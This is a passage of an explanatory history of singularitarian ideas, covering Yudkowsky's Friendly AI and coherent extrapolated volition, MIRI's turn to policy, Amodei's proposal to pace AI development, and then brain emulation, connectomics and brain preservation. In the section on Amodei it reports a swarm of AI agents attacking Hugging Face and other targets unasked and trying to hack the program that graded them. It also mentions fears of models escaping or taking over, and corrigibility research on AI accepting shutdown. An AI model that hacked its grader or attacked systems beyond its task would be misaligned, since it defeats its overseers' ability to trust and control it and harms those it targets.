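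He also tried to keep the programmers from imposing their own opinions on the AI. He divided each person into three layers: the complex traits that almost everyone shares, the abilities that vary along a bell curve, and the individual's own beliefs and memories. The AI was to take its morality from the first two. It would add together the preferences of all humanity. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, since each person favours someone different, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another. If 95 per cent of humanity thought equal shares were fair, a minority who each claimed the entire Solar System would not affect the result.

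This protects people from a few selfish individuals but not from large groups. If 60 per cent of people belong to one group and everyone prefers their own group, the preferences do not cancel out, and the result still favours the majority. Yudkowsky was willing to settle the most basic questions of fairness by majority vote, which would make this problem worse.

He could take up safety without giving up speed because he expected safety to add little work. He predicted that a team would spend at most a tenth as many hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so careless rivals would gain little by leaving it out. He also thought that waiting would make the problem harder, because more powerful computers would reduce the genius needed to build an AI but not the genius needed to make it Friendly. He concluded that Friendly AI should come soon after AI first became feasible. He opposed regulation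 partly because he expected lawmakers to choose something like Asimov's laws.

He saw one situation in which this reasoning would fail. With abundant computing power, developers could find an AI by "directed evolution", a search through many possible programs, instead of designing it. Friendliness would then be harder and take up much more of the work, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in such a race, "but not a hundred".

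Some prominent futurists admired the book. Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, wrote that it had begun to fill one of the greatest gaps in the picture of humanity's future. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky himself called his solution to the problem of morality "very tentative" and expected it to need correction or expansion. Three years later he replaced his definition of what a Friendly AI should aim for.

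### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) presented his new answer as an update to the part of the theory that describes the AI's objective. It still started from humanity as a whole but no longer used people's preferences as they are. Under the formula, which LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* quotes, the AI should predict what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together.

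In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and wants to help him will give him box B, because he wants the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of a person's wishes and then to everybody's, and the AI acts on the wishes that converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that nearly all humans might agree that they don't want to become paperclips.

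Extrapolation addresses one weakness of the 2001 scheme. A widespread prejudice based on a false belief would survive if people's preferences were only combined, but it might disappear once everyone knew the truth. CEV also fits the singularitarian rule that everyone should share in the outcome, because it gives the AI's builders no more say than anyone else.

The obvious objection to CEV is that people's wishes may not converge. CEV could even make them diverge further, because people wish to become different things. A religious believer may wish for stronger faith, while someone else wishes to be free of the faith they grew up with. If the AI acts only where everyone agrees, it may do very little. If it accepts less agreement, somebody has to decide how much is enough, which gives the programmers back some of the power that CEV was supposed to take away.

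Nobody knew how to build coherent extrapolated volition either. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a warning that anyone who tried to write it with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Deciding whose wishes a machine should serve also leaves open how to make the machine serve them.

Yudkowsky was dissatisfied with the text almost at once. He joked in its opening lines that it would not be out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days. The LessWrong Wiki explains that he thought he had confused a procedure for starting a superintelligence with a description of a good place to live. In June 2004, he stressed on the SL4 mailing list that humanity's extrapolated will could change the procedure, or choose to write something other than a Friendly AI. CEV was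 therefore meant to be a safe beginning, and people might never live under it.

He did not abandon the idea completely. Arbital describes CEV as something to do with a very advanced AI only "if you're extremely confident of your ability to align it on complicated targets". Nobody has that confidence yet, so CEV became an aim for the distant future. The institute's researchers turned to more modest aims. In 2015 Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two colleagues published a paper on "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They tried to write down goals that would make an AI accept a shutdown button without trying to press or disable it, but found no fully satisfactory answer even in a simple mathematical setting.

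### Thiel, the Summits and DeepMind

The SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky defended CEV, was the movement's main discussion group. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The movement also needed money and a wider audience. In 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley and concentrated on the dangers of AI, which few scientists in the field were studying.

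Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for the Singularity Summits, which the institute at first ran with Stanford University. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first summit, in 2006, a "coming-out party" for transhumanism in the Bay Area. Thiel also attended the 2009 Summit, according to a Big Think extract from Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*.

The Summits' best-known effect was on DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. According to the usual story, its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to the 2010 Summit hoping to meet Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced them to him at a party in Thiel's house, and Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel's venture capital firm then became an early investor. The investment is well documented, but the story of the party comes from participants' memories. Even if the story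 is accurate, the founders had already chosen their goal and might have found the money elsewhere.

In February 2023, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about his own company, but he was also teasing a man who opposed his work, and he did not explain how Yudkowsky had influenced the decision.

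Yudkowsky's documented influence was on how people thought about artificial general intelligence and whom they met. Other writers credit him with more than the evidence supports. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, calls Yudkowsky "the founder of the field" of artificial general intelligence. Researchers had aimed at general intelligence since the 1950s, and the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997.

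The institute stayed small throughout this period, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold its name, web domain and the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to start. The next month the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The sale separated two meanings of "singularity" that the Summit had presented together since 2006. The university kept the word, and the researchers continued to work on the problem of superintelligence under a name that ordinary computer scientists could accept.

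MIRI then attracted more donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency in 2021.

### The call for a halt

This money did not produce a solution. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to track the chips needed for these runs and to be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by airstrike. MIRI announced in January 2024 that it had moved its priorities from research to policy and public communication. It now seeks an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better.

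Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to the public in September 2025 in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing its goals, and that nobody can tell from the numbers what it would pursue once it became far more capable. They expect its goals to differ from ours in ways that training cannot reliably prevent, and they argue that a superintelligence with almost any such goals would take the resources that people need to live.

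This is close to the bad case that Yudkowsky had described in 2001. Like evolution, training a large neural network is a search for a working program, done with vast computing power, and it leaves no obvious place to put the goal system he had designed. He had assumed that brilliant programmers would build a mind whose parts they understood. When that assumption failed, so did his estimate that Friendliness would take a tenth of the work, which had been his reason for thinking that a safe project could also be fast.

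Yudkowsky's early doubts about bans also apply to his new proposal. In 2001 he could see no way to stop every party from developing AI. He wrote that before anyone claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing, he would like to see them get rid of nuclear weapons as a test, which no one has done. The treaty he now proposes would cover only the largest concentrations of chips, but it would still need the international unity that he once called imaginary.

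### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants AI companies to keep building, but more slowly. He saw little sense in the pause that some people proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying their safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* what had changed. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the Internet.

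He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

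Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use it well. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

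He also argued that the chance of disaster is not fixed but depends on how people build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but they think no one yet knows a safe way to build it. They and Amodei disagree largely about whether researchers can learn from today's models how to control much stronger ones. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods that work on a system too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to, and that nobody will get a second attempt.

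Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to adopt the embedded evaluators. Elon Musk's support was more limited. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released model, but not from a model that escapes during training, which Amodei feared. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, Alberto reports that Hassabis also supported the proposal, while Donald Trump refused to slow down. Alberto found that some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing and others thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

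In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the winner set the rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, he points out, was already beating OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was more worried about AI than Amodei, had criticised him several months earlier. In January, Amodei (2026) had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism", which he defined partly as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using such words to dismiss people more worried than he was, while committing himself to the race.

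The slowdown is also milder than the word suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei explained it, on the day in November when Anthropic's shares began trading, by comparing AI development to a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour and could now do 200, but decides to do only 90. By that comparison, a company that paces itself still moves one and a half times as fast as before. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. Anthropic may be going more slowly than it could, but outsiders can confirm that only if the evaluators learn how fast it could go.

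### The "age of miracles"

Some commentators take Amodei for a singularitarian because he has promised an "age of miracles". Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* traces the phrase, which does not come from his essays, to a 42-minute video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026. "If we do this right", Amodei said, people can create an age of miracles and solve problems that have defeated them for millennia. He predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in less than a decade. Anthropic's prospectus, a document with legal consequences, was more cautious, saying that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach.

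Torres (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* that the talk of cures hides a wish to replace humanity with posthumans. Torres's best evidence is a passage in which Amodei predicts that people will fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction. Amodei calls this "biological freedom", which resembles the extropians' morphological freedom. This is a transhumanist hope by the usual definition, but it doesn't show that he wants posthumans to replace everyone else. Torres also quotes a second video, in which Amodei gives a vaguer date for the cures, perhaps five, ten or fifteen years away, and says "we're going to try to do it as fast as we can". That remark is hard to reconcile with his essays on pacing.

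Amodei avoids the movement's language. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) disliked how some AI company leaders speak of the future as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel gave radical predictions about AI a "sci-fi" tone that made people take them less seriously.

### Those who kept the older hope

Altman has used the word "singularity" more freely. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, he wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected people to experience it as a series of manageable steps, because each wonder soon becomes routine. He wanted researchers to align AI with what people want over the long term, and companies then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. When he endorsed pacing fifteen months later,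 he changed his mind about how fast to build superintelligence more than about whether to build it.

Goertzel broke with Yudkowsky's view much earlier, although he had been the Singularity Institute's director of research. In 2010 he published a criticism of what he called the institute's "scary idea", that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He thought the institute had never properly argued for this. He preferred to build systems of growing intelligence, study how they behave and teach them well, and he has since promoted a decentralised network that no single company or government would control. Such a network would prevent one owner from dictating an AI's values, but it would also make a dangerous system much harder to switch off.

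Kurzweil's views have hardly changed. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both his forecast dates and still expected people to take part in the change by merging their minds with machines. He acknowledges the dangers but expects people to manage them as they have managed those of earlier technologies. David Wood still hopes for a wonderful outcome but thinks it depends on safety principles that governments have yet to adopt, so he is closer to Amodei than to Kurzweil on policy.

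Wood uses the name "singularitarian" most plainly of all these people. Kurzweil adopted it in 2005, and Singularity University's parent company still has "Singularity" in its name, though few of its customers would call themselves singularitarians. MIRI dropped the word in 2013, and Altman writes of a singularity without claiming to belong to any movement. Today the name appears at least as often in the writing of critics such as Torres, who apply it to people who never chose it.

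## Uploading a mind to a computer

Most proposals for uploading follow the plan in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Technicians would build the emulation from a detailed scan of the brain. They would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to understand how the brain produces thought.

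The roadmap distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, even a convincing chatbot imitation of a dead person is not an upload.

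### From a brain to a running model

The first step is to stop the brain from decaying. One method replaces much of its water with antifreeze and cools it to a glassy state below −130 °C. Another uses aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place, and some technicians combine the two. Damage begins before technicians arrive, because clots block the blood vessels and cells break down soon after the heart stops. Preservation also ends all electrical activity in the brain, but this is probably less serious. Surgeons sometimes cool patients enough to stop the heart and the brain's electrical activity for half an hour, and these patients routinely recover, so long-term memory cannot depend on continuous electrical activity. A dying person's last few minutes of experience might still be lost.

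The next step is scanning, in which a machine usually cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and an electron microscope photographs each one. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so losing a single slice can interrupt the tracing of every fibre that passed through it. Electron microscopes also show little about molecules, such as the receptors that determine how strongly a cell responds to a signal. Expansion microscopy may do better. It swells the tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can resolve the connections while chemical labels mark particular proteins.

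Software then traces each cell through thousands of images. It sometimes fuses two neurons into one or cuts a fibre short, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Any they overlook leave false or missing connections in the finished mind.

After tracing, modellers must work out how each cell and each synapse (a contact where one neuron signals to another) behaves. The images don't reveal much of this behaviour, so modellers infer it from the shapes of cells, molecular labels or recordings of living brains. This step poses the greatest risk to a person's memories and character, because a plausible but wrong guess can produce a working brain that is no longer that person's.

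Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a simple model of a whole mouse brain takes one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics chip holds, although such a chip calculates fast enough. Max Schons, one of the report's authors, describes a human-scale attempt in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to compute. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. The model is not an upload of that person, because such scans are far too coarse to show single cells and each simulated neuron had only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

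Finally, the model needs a body, either a robot or a simulated one in a simulated world. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that accurate behaviour would require only the brain and some parts of the body. A map of the fruit fly's entire nervous system, described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, suggests that local circuits outside the brain control much of the fly's behaviour. An upload without some equivalent of human hormones and a gut might also have different moods and appetites from the original person.

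### How much detail is enough

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. A level 4 model includes the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds the currents through each cell's membrane, level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals cells use for signaling and metabolism, and level 7 adds proteins. Each finer level requires more computing power but less understanding, because the physics of a membrane is better known than the function of a brain region.

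In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two participants hoped that a coarser model would do, and two thought that early emulations might have to include the structure of protein complexes. The group settled on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At that resolution, a human brain with a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres gives roughly 10²¹ points. Storing one byte per point would take about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirement at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

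These figures are useful only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level below which the fine details stop mattering. Computers have it, so an engineer can emulate an old machine bit by bit without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies affect large ones, and nobody can predict the large ones without the small. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain resembled a turbulent fluid in this respect. Experiments have not yet settled whether it does.

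### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a very different operation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull, measures the outermost layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program until satisfied that the two feel the same. The surgeon then removes that layer and starts on the next. By the end, the skull is empty, a computer does all the thinking, and the surgeon disconnects the old body, which dies. In later versions, tiny machines replace the neurons one at a time.

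Many people find it easier to believe that Moravec's patient survives than that a patient whose brain is sliced and scanned does. This question of personal identity has its own literature. The gradual method also has a technical advantage, because the surgeon can compare each piece of the model with living tissue and adjust it until the two agree, whereas a dead brain no longer responds.

But gradual replacement requires instruments far beyond any that exist. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, even a worm. The record for mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent complete recordings of a mammal's brain. Scanning preserved tissue avoids this problem because technicians can take years to do it. The button is also a weak safeguard. People can lose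 small amounts of brain tissue without noticing, so the patient might approve many small errors that add up to a different mind. Sandberg and Bostrom put gradual replacement in an appendix and built their roadmap around destructive scanning.

### What researchers have mapped

A connectome is a complete map of the connections in a nervous system. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons, after more than ten years of work. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, based on one seven-day-old female. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for it, and hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected the tracing. The current version has 139,255 neurons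 and about 50 million synapses. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 2,701,601 connections between pairs of neurons, leaving out the weakest.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest, from the MICrONS project, is a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). It is especially valuable because the researchers measured how more than 70,000 neurons responded while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*). The map contains about 500 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. In a human sample of similar size, they have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

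| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Largest map that shows synapses | Cost of a whole map at $100 per neuron | At $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 0.0175 mm³ | Whole brain | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 mm³ | 1 mm³, or 0.2% | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 1 mm³, or about a millionth | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

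The volumes come from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping each neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects about $1 by 2030. If the cost does not fall as projected, no government could afford to map one human brain.

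The estimated cost and time of mapping a whole mouse brain have fallen steeply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected the work to take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five of those years, at a cost of $200–300 million, and people would then correct the tracing for another $7–21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the correction would take about 100,000 person-years. By 2026, Schons thought that $100 million and five years could be enough, based on expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and Google's tracing program PATHFINDER, which can process about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

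The new figure looks optimistic. At PATHFINDER's rate, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, they equal about 3,700 years of full-time labour, and at the $70,000 a year implied by Wellcome's lower estimate, the wages alone would be about $260 million. The new figure therefore depends on barcodes removing most of the remaining work. E11 Bio (2024), the non-profit that develops the barcodes, expects them to help cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold, but nobody has yet used the method on a whole mouse brain.

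### Eon's virtual fly

On 7 March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The next day, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that it was "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain how this accuracy was measured. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more careful account without the figure. It described the fly as a combination of brain and body models that other researchers had already published.

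| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Measured in one real fly |
| Strength of each connection | Taken from the number of synapses |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Predicted by software from the images |
| Firing threshold and timing of each neuron | One set of values for the whole brain |
| Vision | A separate model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
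| How strongly brain signals affect movement | Chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

A group at Berkeley produced the brain model in 2024. Each of its neurons adds up incoming signals, leaks some of the charge away, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), reports that the group tested the model's predictions by activating the same cells in living flies, and that some held while others failed. This is evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about simple reflexes.

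Eon's demonstration adds less evidence than the video suggests. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used only a handful, each linked to a behaviour such as turning or grooming. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means the lifelike gait, which probably impressed viewers most, is not evidence about the brain model. The brain model had also already produced the signals for feeding and grooming before it had a body. Eon itself warns that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

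Schons requires an emulation to include at least a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, signalling systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He judges that no existing model has all of these. Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories, and even a perfect copy of its wiring would not change that.

### Why a wiring diagram does not fix behaviour

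Suppose one neuron connects to another through twenty synapses, and the second neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. It fires if each synapse adds 0.4 millivolts, for a total of 8, but not if each adds 0.3, for a total of 6. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. A brain has millions or billions of such values, and learning changes many of them without adding or removing a connection.

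The body's state matters as well. A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, largely because chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole groups of neurons behave. A wiring diagram also leaves much unexplained. Biologists have had one for the worm C. elegans for forty years, and models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has a complete emulation of it.

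Passive recordings of a living brain help but are often not enough, because two models with different settings can match everything researchers have observed and then diverge in a new situation. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what happens to the rest. They hope researchers can learn how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure nearly everything, and then apply it to mammals, where they can't.

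A convincing test of an emulation would work the same way. Modellers would set their parameters with part of the data and then predict data they had not seen, including the effects of silencing a neuron or putting the animal in an unfamiliar place. They should also run the model with its connections scrambled. If a virtual fly with random wiring still walks and grooms convincingly, its behaviour comes from the controllers rather than the wiring.

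That would show that a generic fly had been emulated, but uploading requires emulating a particular individual. By the roadmap's criterion, an individual emulation's activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it must keep most of the original's memories and skills. Experimenters could train one mouse to fear a certain sound and leave its littermate untrained, then emulate both without telling the modellers which was which. Only the trained mouse's emulation should react to the sound. Nobody can do this yet, but success would be much stronger evidence than any video.

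Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing an emulated person with a personal version of the Turing test, which the emulation passes if acquaintances cannot tell it from the original. A language model trained on enough letters and recordings might also pass. A better test would use information the emulation could get only from the brain. For example, a volunteer could memorise a random list of words, leave a sealed copy and tell nobody, and the emulation would then have to recite the list. Even a perfect score would not show whether the emulation was conscious or was the same person.

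### Preserving brains until the technology exists

People who expect to die before anyone can emulate a human brain may hope to have theirs preserved. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which two researchers described in 2015, is the method that best suits uploading. Aldehydes first fix the brain's structure, and deep cold then keeps it stable. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a pig brain that looked well preserved under an electron microscope. The procedure turns the brain's proteins into a rigid mesh, which makes ordinary biological revival very unlikely, so most supporters expect the patient to return as an emulation.

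In 2018 Nectome, an American company whose co-founder helped develop the method, opened a waiting list for it with a refundable deposit of $10,000. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed up. The process should begin while blood is still flowing, so Nectome planned to offer it to terminally ill people under assisted-dying laws, and called it "100 percent fatal". That April the MIT Media Lab ended its connection with the company, explaining that neuroscientists do not know whether any method preserves all the molecules that matter for memory. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) found nowhere that allows preservation to start before the heart stops, even for patients who have chosen assisted death.

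In October 2025, 334 US physicians, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties, completed a survey on the online platform Sermo for a payment of $28 or $43. Researchers asked them to imagine a patient whom technicians preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose brain scans and biopsies then showed intact structure down to the synapses. The physicians estimated how likely it was that this brain still held much of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future. The median estimate was 25.5 per cent.

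The 25.5 per cent figure applies to an ideal case in which preservation has visibly worked, so it does not estimate the chance that anyone will actually be revived. Asked simply whether preservation might one day allow revival, 47 per cent of respondents found the idea implausible and 28 per cent plausible. Few physicians study how the brain stores memories. Two of the paper's three authors work for organisations with an interest in preservation, the European Biostasis Foundation and Apex Neuroscience. The paper also compares the 25.5 per cent with the rate at which patients survive resuscitation after cardiac arrest, but that rate is based on actual survivors, and no preserved patient has ever been revived.

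Neuroscientists are somewhat more hopeful. The same team reports that the median neuroscientist in an earlier survey gave ideal preservation a 40 per cent chance of keeping enough of the brain for at least one possible method of revival. That survey, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), covered 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its pattern of connections and the strength of its synapses. However, the respondents did not agree on which physical features are critical, and preservers need to know this.

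### Whether uploads or superintelligence come first

The early singularitarians expected superintelligence to come first and then provide uploading, in line with Worley's advice to leave other work until afterwards. An AI project needed only programmers and computers, while most transhumanists assumed that scanning a brain would take advanced nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before. A superintelligence could also invent the scanner and offer uploading to everyone at once, which suited the movement's rule that all should share in the outcome.

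Robin Hanson, an economist who argued with Vinge about the singularity, expected uploading to come before human-level AI. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, he compared uploading to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer who can emulate the old machine doesn't have to understand the software, and someone who can emulate neurons doesn't have to understand thought. He believed that AI researchers do have to understand it and that they were making slow progress. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which companies copy their best emulated workers by the million, wages fall close to the cost of running them, and output doubles every month or so. He meant this mainly as a forecast and did not claim that everyone would like such a world.

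Others want emulations to come first because they would start with human values. Andregg, whose company Hanson advises, argues that a faithful upload would keep a person's memories, relationships and moral intuitions while running fast enough to keep up with AI. On this view, emulated people could help make AI safe before anyone builds superintelligence, or take part in a world that has it. Schons also hoped at first that brain emulation would reduce the risks of AI, but AI has advanced so quickly that he is now less certain it would.

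One objection is that research on emulation may hasten AI. Long before anyone can emulate a person, neuroscientists may learn enough about brain circuits for engineers to build a brain-like AI with human abilities but without human values. Bostrom raised this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eon's plans give it some support, since Andregg lists discovering evolution's "intelligence algorithms" as one purpose of emulation. Emulations would also only postpone the problem of AI, because thousands of fast, copied researchers could build a superintelligence. An uploaded person could also be dangerous, since a dictator's upload, for example, would keep the dictator's values.

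In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a clearer goal than AI, since nobody could say how far AI was from success. The positions have since partly reversed. Researchers now measure AI's progress every few months, while Zanichelli and colleagues complain that their own field has no standard way to judge an emulation, and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Schons expects a human emulation within a few decades, and is hopeful partly because of AI programs that trace neurons. Hanson was right that emulators need little theory of how thinking works, but he underestimated how far AI researchers could get without one.

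Superintelligence is therefore likely to arrive before emulation unless governments delay it for decades. A pause of a few months or years, such as Bostrom and Amodei favour, would be too short to change that. If everyone who died during the pause were preserved, and one in four could eventually return, a year's delay would mean about 41 million permanent deaths instead of 55 million. So far, preservation organisations have stored only several hundred people.

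## Merging human minds with artificial intelligence

Uploading would replace the brain with a computer, while merging would keep the living brain and join AI to it. People can approach a full merger by degrees:

- A person uses AI as a tool. She asks a chatbot for a fact or a draft and judges the answer herself.
- She relies on AI for most of her decisions, such as whom to hire and which medical treatment to accept, and rarely checks its advice.
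- She has a brain–computer interface, so signals pass between her brain and a computer without her hands, eyes or voice.
- Artificial parts do much of her thinking. A machine handles some of her remembering, reasoning and planning, and her brain uses the results as it uses its own.

A brain implant does not always merge a person with AI more closely than a phone does. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. In *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain". But the device Vance describes turns signals from the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement into cursor movements. When Arbaugh plays chess with it, he chooses the moves. Someone without an implant who lets a chatbot settle every question has handed over more of her thinking.

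### Where one mind would begin

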